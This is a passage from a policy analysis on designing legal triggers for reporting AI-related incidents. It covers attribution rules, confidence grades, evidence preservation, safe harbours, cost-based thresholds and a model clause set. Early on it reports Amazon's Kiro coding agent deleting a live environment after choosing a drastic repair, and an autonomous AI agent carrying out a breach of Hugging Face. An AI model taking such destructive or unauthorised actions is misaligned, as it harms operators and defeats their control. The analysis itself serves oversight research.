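In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the changes, but argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That may be right, but whether Kiro was a but-for cause depends on what would have happened that day if it had chosen a less drastic repair. If the newspaper's sources are correct, the access settings and Kiro's decision were probably both but-for causes, because either narrower access or a less drastic repair would have prevented the deletion of the environment.

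Ezell and colleagues class excessive access to tools as a contextual factor, meaning a condition in the agent's surroundings, and flawed decision-making as a cognitive error by the agent. Amazon's fix was to require peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which makes sense whichever of the two caused the incident.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor sided with the newspaper. Its entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), classifies the event as an AI incident caused directly by a malfunction. An AI system wrote that text, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the newspaper reported that the engineers had allowed them. A regulator that copied the entry would record a stronger accusation than the original sources made.

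Most severity thresholds would probably exclude this outage, because it made only a billing dashboard unavailable in one region. But the same dispute could easily arise after a larger outage, and a statute would then need to name someone to settle it.

### Who decides that an AI link exists

The operator can usually decide fastest, because its staff know which tools they used and what they did with the output. The vendor knows more about the model. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider judges whether there is a causal link and also investigates the incident. A regulator has less of a stake in the outcome and can demand records, but it may have few people who can read them. An independent investigator is the most credible but also the slowest.

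The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why more than one party needs to be able to establish an AI link. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could tell that AI was involved but did not publicly identify the system. If the vendor alone could have established an AI link, the official record would not have mentioned AI for those five days.

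*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends more reliable attribution of AI agents, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent that took it. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which the EU's rules do not require. The brief covers the most advanced models, but the same problem arises when the vendor of a demand forecast investigates itself.

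Independent investigators can also record several causes instead of choosing one. In 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of looking at a phone. It also found that Uber's weak safety procedures had contributed, including its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent about the automation. A report form that allowed only "user error" as a cause would have left out the second finding.

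A sensible rule would let the operator, the vendor or an injured person open a case by alleging an AI link. Any plausible allegation would be enough for a provisional report, an early report that the reporter corrects later. The operator and the vendor could record their disagreement in the same file, but only the regulator could record that the AI system had played no part. The regulator would call in independent investigators for deaths and for repeated disputes about the same product. It would spend some staff time on weak allegations, but this rule would stop a company from ending an inquiry into its own product.

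### Presumptions when evidence is missing or too complex

Sometimes nobody can decide whether AI caused an incident, because the evidence is missing or too hard to interpret. The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this problem in compensation claims for defective products. It expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 lets a court presume some of these unless the defendant proves otherwise.

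According to Chambers, a legal publisher, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke certain mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. These presumptions do not cover causation, which the claimant can establish by showing that the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. A court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

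If the manufacturer in the injury case refuses a court order to hand over the log of the warning, the court can presume that the system was defective. A crash is typical of a system that warns too late, so the court may well presume the causal link too. If the manufacturer discloses everything but experts still cannot explain why the system lost the lane, the driver can rely on complexity, but must still show that a defect was likely. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows whether courts will apply the disclosure presumption to mere technical breaches or only when key information is missing.

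The presumption about withheld evidence suits a reporting duty. Without it, a company that loses its logs has less to report than one that keeps them. A rule could treat an event as connected to AI if the records needed to confirm or exclude a link are missing and the reporter was required to keep them. The FCC's default for outages of unknown size works the same way.

The presumption based on complexity is a poor fit for reporting, because a court applies it only after a claimant has shown that the causal link is likely. In the first days after an outage, there may be no claimant and nobody able to show that. Since filing a report costs far less than paying damages, a reporting rule can exclude complexity as a reason for not filing.

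Whichever presumption applies, it should decide only whether the company files a report. Logs may be missing because the company had something to hide or because a disk filled up, so their absence is weak evidence of what the AI system did. If an authority recorded every such case as a probable AI failure, its statistics would measure bad record-keeping. The presumption should also have no effect in a later lawsuit, where the court has its own rules.

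### Confidence grades from drug safety

Drug regulators have long recorded how strongly they believe that a drug caused a reaction. The most widely used scale comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs the WHO's drug-monitoring programme. The table simplifies the scale's six categories and gives a possible AI version of each.

| Category | Drug safety | Possible AI version |
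|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, and the reaction fades when the patient stops the drug | Replaying saved inputs reproduces the fault, and correcting it reduces the harm in simulation |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, and other causes are unlikely | Logs show a fault at the right time, and other causes can't account for all the harm |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could explain the reaction | The system was in use, but other causes could account for all the harm |
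| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | Logs show that the output was sound or that nobody acted on it |
| Conditional | More data are needed or under examination | The vendor has not yet sent its logs |
| Unassessable | The data are insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to them | The logs no longer exist |

The last two categories are particularly useful for AI because they separate cases that still need evidence from cases that will never have enough. A suspected cause is also easier to retest in software than in medicine. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but an engineer can rerun a model on the same inputs as often as necessary if someone saved the model and the inputs.

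In drug safety, another good explanation lowers the grade, because doctors usually want to know which of several possible causes produced the reaction. But in the outage case, evidence that the generator trip was a cause is not evidence that the forecast wasn't one too. So in the AI versions in the table, the question is whether other causes account for *all* the harm.

The Naranjo score, a ten-question checklist for the same purpose, has this problem too. Each answer adds or subtracts points, and the total classifies the case as doubtful (0 or below), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8) or definite (9 or more). Suppose an analyst adapts it to the outage case. The outage followed the forecast (+2), there was another possible cause (−1), and objective evidence confirms the forecast error (+1). With the other questions unanswered, the total is 2, or "possible", even if simple arithmetic shows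 that the error added 300 megawatts to the outage.

Assessors can also disagree widely. At a Brazilian hospital, three health professionals with different backgrounds used the WHO-UMC system to grade 90 suspected reactions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.096, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For illustration, if two assessors would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.096 would mean they agreed about 46% of the time. The final grade was probable or possible for 77.8% of the reactions.

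The Naranjo score did much better in its original 1981 test. Two physicians and four pharmacists graded 63 suspected reactions, and pairs of them agreed on 38% to 63% of cases without the score and on 83% to 92% with it. However, the people who designed the score also ran the test. Assessors can also agree and still be wrong. *Causality Assessment Methods*, a page from the consultancy ProductLife Group, lists subjectivity among the limitations of the WHO-UMC system and notes that the system gives no numerical probability.

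The duty to report should therefore not depend on the line between possible and probable, where assessors are likely to disagree most. Grades are better used to sort reports after they arrive. An authority could have two people grade a sample independently, publish how often they agreed, and rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement. Even a well-made grade applies to only one case, and UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report.

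### How a provisional report changes

A grade is only as good as the evidence available on the day. The injury case might develop as follows, with illustrative dates.

| Day | New evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The driver complains, and the car's log confirms that the system had been on | Possible |
| 20 | Cabin video shows the driver looking down when the warning sounded | Unlikely |
| 75 | A replay shows that the system had lost the lane five seconds before it warned | Probable |

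The downgrade on day 20 was an understandable mistake. The video is evidence about the driver, but it does not show that the system worked. If the manufacturer had been able to withdraw its report that day, nobody would have had much reason to run the replay.

Each change of grade should therefore stay on file with its date, the evidence for it and the name of the person who made it. The regulator could then see whether one company downgrades far more of its cases than others. Older cases have had more time to change grade, so the regulator could compare years fairly by counting each case at the grade it had after, say, 90 days.

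Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. According to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. The deletion may have corrected a careless draft or protected the company's reputation. A recorded reason for the deletion would have let later readers tell which.

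Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". It also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Under a rule that counts wrong advice when a person accepts it, that is an AI contribution, even though Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, but that doesn't settle whether AI advice contributed.

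The EU already requires repeated updates on incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes an initial report, intermediate reports every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. A company that lacks some information at first must record the gap. These details come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. The Commission's template seems to have no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A form for ambiguous incidents would need that field, as well as fields for the current and previous grades.

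### The evidence to keep

Most disputes about AI causes come down to a few kinds of record. The table shows what each would contribute to the injury case.

| Record | Injury case | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software release in the car and a copy that still runs | Whether other cars have the same fault |
| Inputs | Camera and radar data from the last minute | What the system could have detected |
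| Outputs | Steering commands, lane estimates and the time of each warning | When the system first failed |
| Overrides | The driver's steering, braking and earlier responses to warnings | Whether the driver could have prevented the crash |
| Configuration changes | Settings and recent updates | Whether a change came just before the fault |

For an AI agent, the configuration has to include its permissions, since the two sides in the AWS dispute disagreed about them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft framework from a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Members would preserve permissions, prompts, tool calls, identities, credentials and traces of what the agent did. They would file a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish the basic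 facts within 30. A company would have to report an incident even if it believed its agent was working in a simulation.

Technical logs are not enough when people approved what the AI system did. Sidhu and colleagues recommend also keeping the organisational context, such as approval procedures and changes made after deployment. In the ignition case, that would include the name of the manager who approved the trimming plan and what they could see at the time. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns. A carmaker could limit these by storing cabin video only for the minute before a crash.

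How long to keep records depends on how long the harm takes to appear. Companies that follow the code for general-purpose models keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but the AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for a minimum of only six months. With the exponential delays assumed earlier for the ignition case, about 61% of the fires from postponed trimming would start after six months, when the utility could already have deleted the ranking. A drafter should set a retention period for each task that is at least as long as the look-back window.

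### Changing the system before anyone has examined it

Fixing an AI system after an accident can destroy the evidence. Under Article 73, a provider that has reported a serious incident must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, such alterations include software updates, replaced hardware and configuration changes to components directly involved in the incident, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

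The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so the rule need not delay an urgent repair. That is sensible, because a driver-assistance system that warns drivers too late could injure someone else while officials consider a request. But informing the authorities does not preserve the unrepaired version. A better rule would require the provider to store a working copy of the system and its logs before changing anything, which takes minutes for most software.

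A larger gap is that the ban applies only after the provider has reported. Routine updates and automatic deletion can therefore destroy evidence in the days between the harm and the report. The ban also does not bind the deployer, which may hold the only record of what its staff did with the output. A drafter could require both companies to stop deletion as soon as either knows of an event that exceeds the severity threshold, even if neither suspects the AI system yet. Deletion could resume if the first check finds that no AI system was involved.

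### Safe harbour and non-admission

Companies will be slower to report incidents and keep evidence if the reports and evidence can be used against them. Legislators can protect them to different degrees. Under a non-admission rule, filing a report does not concede fault. A restriction on use keeps the report, or parts of it, out of court. The strongest protection, a safe harbour, shields the company from some penalties or liability for what it discloses.

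The European Commission has adopted a non-admission rule for general-purpose models, though act legal doubts whether it will hold in practice. The US medical-device rule also includes a non-admission provision. Such protections are easy to offer, and ambiguous cases need at least this much because the reporter is passing on a suspicion that may prove wrong. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues for safe harbours because developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.

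One objection is that legal protection for companies that report weakens accountability. A manufacturer could report a defect, gain immunity and leave injured drivers, who never agreed to this arrangement, to pay their own hospital bills. The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to make safer products, and a generous safe harbour would weaken that incentive.

US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits, but lawyers can still use the factual reports by its investigators. An AI rule could similarly protect the company's early opinion about the cause while leaving the logs, software and video available to anyone who sues. Under such a rule, the driver in the injury case could not use the manufacturer's early opinion that AI was a "possible" cause as an admission, but could still obtain the record showing when the system lost the lane.

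Protection can also have conditions. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* cites NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as an example. That system works alongside a waiver under which the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes. An AI safe harbour could similarly cover only the regulator's penalties, and only for companies that report on time and keep their evidence. If a legislature wanted to limit lawsuits as well, it would owe victims another source of money. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault compensation, which pays people quickly without establishing who was to blame.

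Whether companies need a safe harbour to report AI incidents is less certain. SAFE offers no formal one, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But agreeing with a draft is easy, and the real test will be whether the first member with an embarrassing incident and a pending lawsuit reports it. A pilot safe harbour limited to regulatory penalties would give some evidence either way while leaving injured people's legal claims intact.

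## Setting the threshold by the costs of missed and needless reports

Any reporting trigger, however carefully worded, will miss some events that an AI system contributed to and require reports on others that it did not. A looser attribution rule misses fewer relevant events but produces more needless reports, so how loose the rule should be depends on what each kind of error costs. The dollar amounts and error rates in the worked examples below are illustrative.

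### The basic rule

Let c be the cost of one report, including the company's time to prepare it and the authority's time to read it. Let B be the value of learning about one event to which an AI system really did contribute, mostly because someone can then prevent similar events. If p is the probability that the AI system contributed, a report is worth p × B on average. Filing it is worthwhile when that exceeds c, or in other words when

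p > c/B

If a report costs $4,000 and learning of a true case is worth $100,000, an incident is worth reporting when the probability that AI contributed to it exceeds 4%. A grid operator that sees a 10% chance that its AI forecast enlarged an outage should therefore report it, even though the forecast probably made no difference.

This is far below the "more probable than not" standard that courts use in damages claims. A 50% cut-off would be right only if B were $8,000, twice the cost of a report. It makes more sense in a lawsuit, where wrongly ordering a defendant to pay is about as bad as wrongly refusing to compensate a victim, than in incident reporting, where a needless report only wastes some working hours.

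Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide when a test result justifies treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a 4% reporting cut-off, the odds are one to 24. Missing a true case loses $100,000 but saves the $4,000 report, so the net loss is $96,000, or 24 times the cost of a needless report.

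Companies should not have to estimate p for each event, because they have a stake in the answer and even trained assessors disagree on such judgments. A drafter can instead apply the formula once to a whole class of events and turn the result into an easily checked condition, such as a forecast error above a certain size.

### What a report costs and what it is worth

The crash-reporting order gives a rough idea of c. NHTSA estimates that a report takes an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer, for a total labour cost of about $253. That figure leaves out the agency's own time. Some commenters, including a carmakers' trade group, disputed the agency's burden estimates, but NHTSA kept them as averages because many reports are straightforward. An ambiguous case would probably take longer, because someone has to find an old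 ranking or ask a vendor for logs. At NHTSA's average hourly rate, $4,000 would pay for about 32 hours.

B is harder to estimate. One way is to multiply the harm a report might prevent by the chance that it does so. The US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at more than $13 million, so if one true report in 130 prevented a death, B would be about $100,000. But B varies between reports, because the first report of a defect can lead to a recall, while the fiftieth may add nothing.

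Reporting can also be valuable when nobody learns from the reports. Wei and Heim cite research on laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. An estimate of B based only on learning would omit that benefit.

### A loose rule and a strict rule

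Suppose a country has 10,000 events in a year that are severe enough to report, and an AI system contributed to 300 of them. A rule's sensitivity is the share of those 300 for which it requires a report. Its specificity is the share of the other 9,700 that it leaves out. Its precision is the share of the resulting reports that are about one of the 300.

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
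| Sensitivity | 80% | 30% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Relevant reports | 240 | 90 |
| Needless reports | 485 | About 49 |
| Relevant events missed | 60 | 210 |
| Precision | 33% | 65% |
| Cost at $4,000 per report | $2.9 million | $0.55 million |
| Net value if B is $100,000 | $21.1 million | $8.4 million |

The people who read the reports would probably prefer the strict rule, since about two in three of its reports are relevant, but they would not see the 210 events it missed. Switching to the loose rule adds 150 relevant reports and about 437 needless ones, at an extra cost of about $2.35 million. The switch is worthwhile if each of the 150 cases is worth more than about $15,600. Equivalently, about 26% of the additional reports are relevant, so the loose rule is better whenever c/B is below 26%.

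Loosening the rule further does not always help. If every operator used an AI system, an involvement test would require reports on all 10,000 events. It would find all 300 relevant cases, worth $30 million, but the reports would cost $40 million. The average event has a 3% chance of being relevant, which is below the 4% cut-off.

Cheaper reports would reverse that result. At NHTSA's figure of $253 per report, 10,000 reports would cost about $2.5 million, and reporting everything would be worth more than either rule. An involvement test therefore suits a short form, or one extra question on a form operators already file, but not a report that requires an investigation.

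### When reviewers can read only 400 reports

The calculation so far assumes that someone reads every report. Suppose instead that the authority can read only 400 a year and learns nothing from the rest. This doesn't affect the strict rule, which produces only about 139 reports. The loose rule produces 725, and a random 400 of them would include about 132 relevant ones. That is still more than the strict rule's 90, but companies have to prepare all 725 reports. At $4,000 per report, the loose rule is better only when B exceeds about $55,300. With B at $100,000, its advantage shrinks from $12.7 million to $1.9 million. If the authority could read fewer than about 272 reports a year, the loose rule would find fewer relevant cases than the strict one.

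Sorting the reports recovers some of this loss. The authority could require reports under the loose rule but have its staff first read those that also meet the strict criteria. If the loose rule covers every event the strict rule does, staff would find 90 relevant cases in the first 139 reports and about 67 more in the remaining 261 or so, for a total of 157. Unread reports would stay on file, and an analyst could search them if a pattern emerged later.

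### Evidence on volume and overload

NHTSA expects 9,574 crash reports and updates a year. These would take companies 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order, and cost about $2.4 million in labour. NHTSA's contact with reporting companies prompted seven recalls in about 13 months, so even at this volume companies would spend less than $400,000 on reports for each recall. That seems worthwhile, although the figure excludes the agency's costs and some of the recalls might have happened anyway.

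Covering near misses could greatly increase the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. If the same were true of AI, a trigger that brought in 100 reports of harm a year could bring in up to 30,000 more by covering near misses. Near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary.

Wei and Heim warn that thresholds set too low could flood the authority with reports of doubtful use. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI companies, where staff have to check large numbers of automated alerts. Neither paper measures how many real cases people overlook as the volume rises. Alarm fatigue, in which people respond less carefully after many false alarms, could plausibly make them overlook more, but a drafter can calculate how severe it would have to be to make the strict rule better.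 Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the relevant reports under the strict rule. With B at $100,000, the loose rule would still be better unless reviewers recognised fewer than about 44% of the relevant reports under it.

California's policy of investigating every reported incident showed that what an authority promises to do with each report may matter as much as the number of reports.

Exemptions that reduce the number of reports can also exclude relevant cases. Some states did not require companies to report data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. According to research cited by Wei and Heim, companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

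Inflation can also increase the number of reports without any change to the rule, because it lowers the real value of a dollar threshold and more events exceed it each year. The US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A drafter can avoid some of this growth by indexing dollar thresholds to prices, as US regulators do for damage from gas pipelines.

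### Correcting the base rate for wrong labels

The choice between the two rules also depends on the base rate, the true share of events that an AI system contributed to. In the example it is 3%. If it were 0.3%, with B still at $100,000, the strict rule would be worth about $660,000 and the loose rule only about $310,000, because nearly all of the loose rule's reports would be needless.

An authority can't take the base rate directly from existing records, because the records leave out some events and operators control how they describe causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures by AI agents, cautions that its counts do not estimate how common such failures are. The counts depend on who publishes, and a single research site supplied the largest block of records.

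If the authority knows how often a rule mislabels events, it can correct for the errors with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain, the reported share combines correct and false positives:

reported share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

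Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The strict rule produced an average of 138.5 reports from 10,000 events, or 1.385%. The formula gives (0.01385 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00885 / 0.295, or 3%, which is the true base rate.

The estimate is very sensitive to specificity when the base rate is low. If the authority assumed the strict rule's specificity was 99% instead of 99.5%, it would estimate a base rate of 1.3%. At 98.5% the estimate would be negative, which shows that the assumed error rates can't be right. If the rule were as likely to flag irrelevant events as relevant ones, the denominator would be zero and the reports would contain no information about the base rate.

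An HIV survey in East Africa shows how uncertain the correction can be. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Edwards and colleagues corrected this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence close to zero or well above 5.3%. About 80% of the variance came from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV.

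To measure the error rates for AI incidents, the authority would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of events, including events that nobody had linked to AI. In a sample of 500, about 15 would involve an AI contribution, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. But the authority could also use the sample to estimate the base rate directly, at 3% plus or minus about 1.5 points, without any formula. The formula is more useful for extending the results to later years or other regions, but this works only if the error rates stay the same. They might change if a well-publicised lawsuit made companies more cautious about what they wrote.

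No correction works when a detector finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked conversations with a food-ordering agent. The judge flagged no defects in one batch where human review confirmed 23. When the reported share is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The US electricity form has a similar problem. It has no box for AI, so a count of zero from its cause boxes would not show how often AI contributed.

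### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects for labeling errors among events the authority knows about. An analyst can estimate how many relevant events are missing from the records by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture.

Suppose manufacturers report 120 crashes in which a driver-assistance system warned too late, insurers' files contain 90, and 30 crashes are on both lists. The manufacturers reported 30 of the insurers' 90 crashes, or one third. If they reported one third of all such crashes, the total is 120 × 3 = 360. The two lists together contain 180 different crashes, so another 180 are on neither. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% interval of about 270 to 450.

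The method can work well with good records. Two Norwegian registers listed 171 and 141 deaths from work injuries between 2000 and 2003, with 98 deaths in both, which implies a total of 246. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) combined four registers and found 246 deaths. The exact match was partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and the four registers may have missed a few deaths. Norway gives every permanent resident an identification number, which made it easy to find the same death in different registers.

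*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) sets out the usual assumptions:

- the lists are independent, so being on one does not change the chance of being on the other
- the population stays the same during the study
- every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list

Independence is the hardest assumption to justify for AI incidents. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' disclosures, incident databases rely on media coverage and miss unreported incidents. The same accident may therefore enter two databases because it made the news, while accidents that no journalist covers are missing from both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in hospital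 records, where the doctors who code a diagnosis often notify the other registers too. It strongly recommends using at least three sources so that analysts can assess the dependence.

More lists do not remove the need for an assumption. In the crash example, suppose the odds of a manufacturer reporting a crash are half as high when the insurers missed it as when they recorded it. The number missing from both lists would be 360 instead of 180, and the total would be 540, but neither list would change. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) used four lists containing 4,400 civilian deaths in the Kosovo war to estimate 9,691 deaths under one assumption and 16,941 under another. They argue that nobody should produce an estimate from a data set if no assumption can be justified for it.

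Matching errors also distort the estimate. If five of the 30 shared crashes went unmatched because the lists gave different dates, the estimate would rise from 360 to 432. AI incident databases carry the same risk. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that the OECD's monitor can split one incident into several entries because news articles about it appear months or years apart. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since they usually appear on only one list. If ten entries on each list were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 360 to about 293.

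The share of missing cases also varies with severity. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared Sweden's official injury register with an insurer's records and estimated that both sources missed 18.1% of injuries that led to no hospital or specialist visit, 8.9% of those that needed outpatient care and 3.4% of those that put someone in hospital. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, applying one correction to all of them would undercount minor events and overcount severe ones.

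An investigator can use capture-recapture within a single incident to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions no log recorded. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) stopped and restarted the programs that forwarded an agent's logs, so that some records disappeared. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs for integrity problems, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277. This worked only with a separate record of what had changed by the end of the run. With the activity logs alone, which lost records during the same interruptions, the interval contained the true number in only 10 runs.

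Theodoro also simulated losses that were a fifth higher for actions that left no trace in the final record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. An authority should therefore check how cases go missing from its lists before trusting the estimate. For crashes, police files are a better second source than another database built from the same news stories.

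### Requiring a weaker AI link for graver harm

If learning about a fatal accident is worth more than learning about a dented bumper, B rises with severity and the cut-off falls. A drafter should therefore set the severity threshold and the attribution rule together. In the table, c stays at $4,000.

| Harm | B | Cut-off | Suitable attribution rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor property damage | $8,000 | 50% | The AI system probably contributed |
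| Injury treated at the scene | $40,000 | 10% | Specific evidence points to the AI system |
| Hospital admission | $100,000 | 4% | The AI system may have contributed |
| Death | $2 million | 0.2% | The AI system was in use |

For deaths, the cut-off is far below the example's base rate of 3%. If that base rate also holds for fatal events, the trigger becomes an involvement test, meaning that a death is worth reporting whenever an AI system was in use, even without other evidence against the system. For hospital admissions, involvement alone isn't quite enough at this cost, but involvement plus a little evidence is.

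Some existing rules already partly follow this approach. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires only a suspected link when someone has died. NHTSA sets a lower severity threshold for automated driving systems because they control more of the driving than Level 2 systems do. The cost rule supports that choice, since a system that does all the driving is more likely to have contributed to any given crash, and a higher p can justify reporting an event with a lower B.

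A sliding scale needs a provision for harm that worsens. If an injured passenger dies three weeks after the crash, a causal link that was too weak to require a report may become strong enough. The deadline should then run from the day the company learns of the death. Minor events below the cut-off can still count towards a rate trigger, so the authority can still learn about them.

An event's severity is also an imperfect guide to what an authority can learn from it. In the ignition case, the same low ranking could lead to a small fire or a disastrous one, and if dozens of utilities use the model, the authority might learn just as much from the small fire. Basing the duty to report on potential harm would account for this, but the company would have to judge what might have happened. It is probably better to base the general duty on actual harm and let the authority set lower thresholds for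 particular products that are widely used or already under suspicion.

### Whether anyone can put a price on B

Nobody can observe B directly, and some people will object to putting a price on warnings about deaths at all. But a legislature can't avoid pricing them by leaving B out of the law. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) points out that a choice of threshold reveals something about the values behind it. If a report costs $4,000, a legislature that requires reports only when an AI contribution is more probable than not in effect values reporting a true case at $8,000.

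Choosing a rule also doesn't require an exact figure. The table gives the net value of each rule in the 10,000-event example, assuming no limit on how much reviewers can read.

| B | Strict rule | Loose rule | Report everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$0.1 million | −$1.7 million | −$38.5 million |
| $10,000 | $0.3 million | −$0.5 million | −$37.0 million |
| $20,000 | $1.2 million | $1.9 million | −$34.0 million |
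| $100,000 | $8.4 million | $21.1 million | −$10.0 million |
| $1 million | $89.4 million | $237.1 million | $260.0 million |

The loose rule is the best of the three for any B between about $15,600 and $618,000. Two people who put B at $30,000 and $300,000 can therefore support the same rule. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) similarly recommends comparing medical tests only over the range of thresholds relevant to the decision, such as 5% to 20%.

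The objection is stronger when most of the value comes from rare disasters. Suppose one true report in 1,000 prevents a disaster that would cost $1 billion. That alone makes B $1 million, so the authority should require reports on everything. If the chance is one in 100,000, preventing disasters adds only $10,000 to B, which on its own would favour the strict rule. The authority can't tell from a few hundred past reports which chance is closer to the truth.

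In that situation a legislature could leave B aside and start from what it can observe. It could decide how many reports the authority's staff can read properly, list the harms it is least willing to miss, and choose the rule that finds the most cases of those harms within that limit. This still requires value judgements, but lawmakers are used to arguing about which harms matter most and how many staff to pay for.

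## Writing the rule and testing it on past incidents

A drafter can fit the choices discussed so far into about ten short clauses. The version below is an illustration with placeholder numbers, which a legislature would have to replace with figures for its own industries.

### A model trigger

1. Reporter: The organisation that uses the AI system must report. If the system is built into a vehicle, the manufacturer must report instead.
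2. Severity threshold: The duty covers a death, a hospital admission, a fire that spreads more than one metre, and a power cut of at least 1 million customer-minutes.
3. Attribution rule: The reporter must report such an event if (a) an AI system performed a listed task within the look-back window, or (b) information from any source reasonably suggests that an AI system may have contributed, however long ago. The listed tasks are driving, forecasting electricity demand and ranking maintenance work.
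4. Look-back window: The window is 30 seconds for driving, 48 hours for forecasts and 24 months for rankings. A ranking counts only if it postponed work, and its 24 months run from the day a crew would otherwise have done that work.
5. Check: Within 30 days of any event above the severity threshold, the reporter must look up what its AI systems did on the listed tasks.
6. Provisional report: The report is due within 5 days for a death or hospital admission and within 15 days for other events. The deadline runs from the day the reporter learns that clause 3 applies or the day the check is due, whichever comes first. The report can give the cause as unknown, and filing it does not admit fault.
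7. Confidence grade: Each report carries one of six grades, from "certain" to "unassessable". The reporter must update the grade as evidence arrives but cannot withdraw the report. Only the authority can record that no AI system contributed.
8. Evidence: The reporter must stop deleting records once an event exceeds the severity threshold, and must store a working copy of the AI system before changing it. If records it had to keep are missing, it must report the event.
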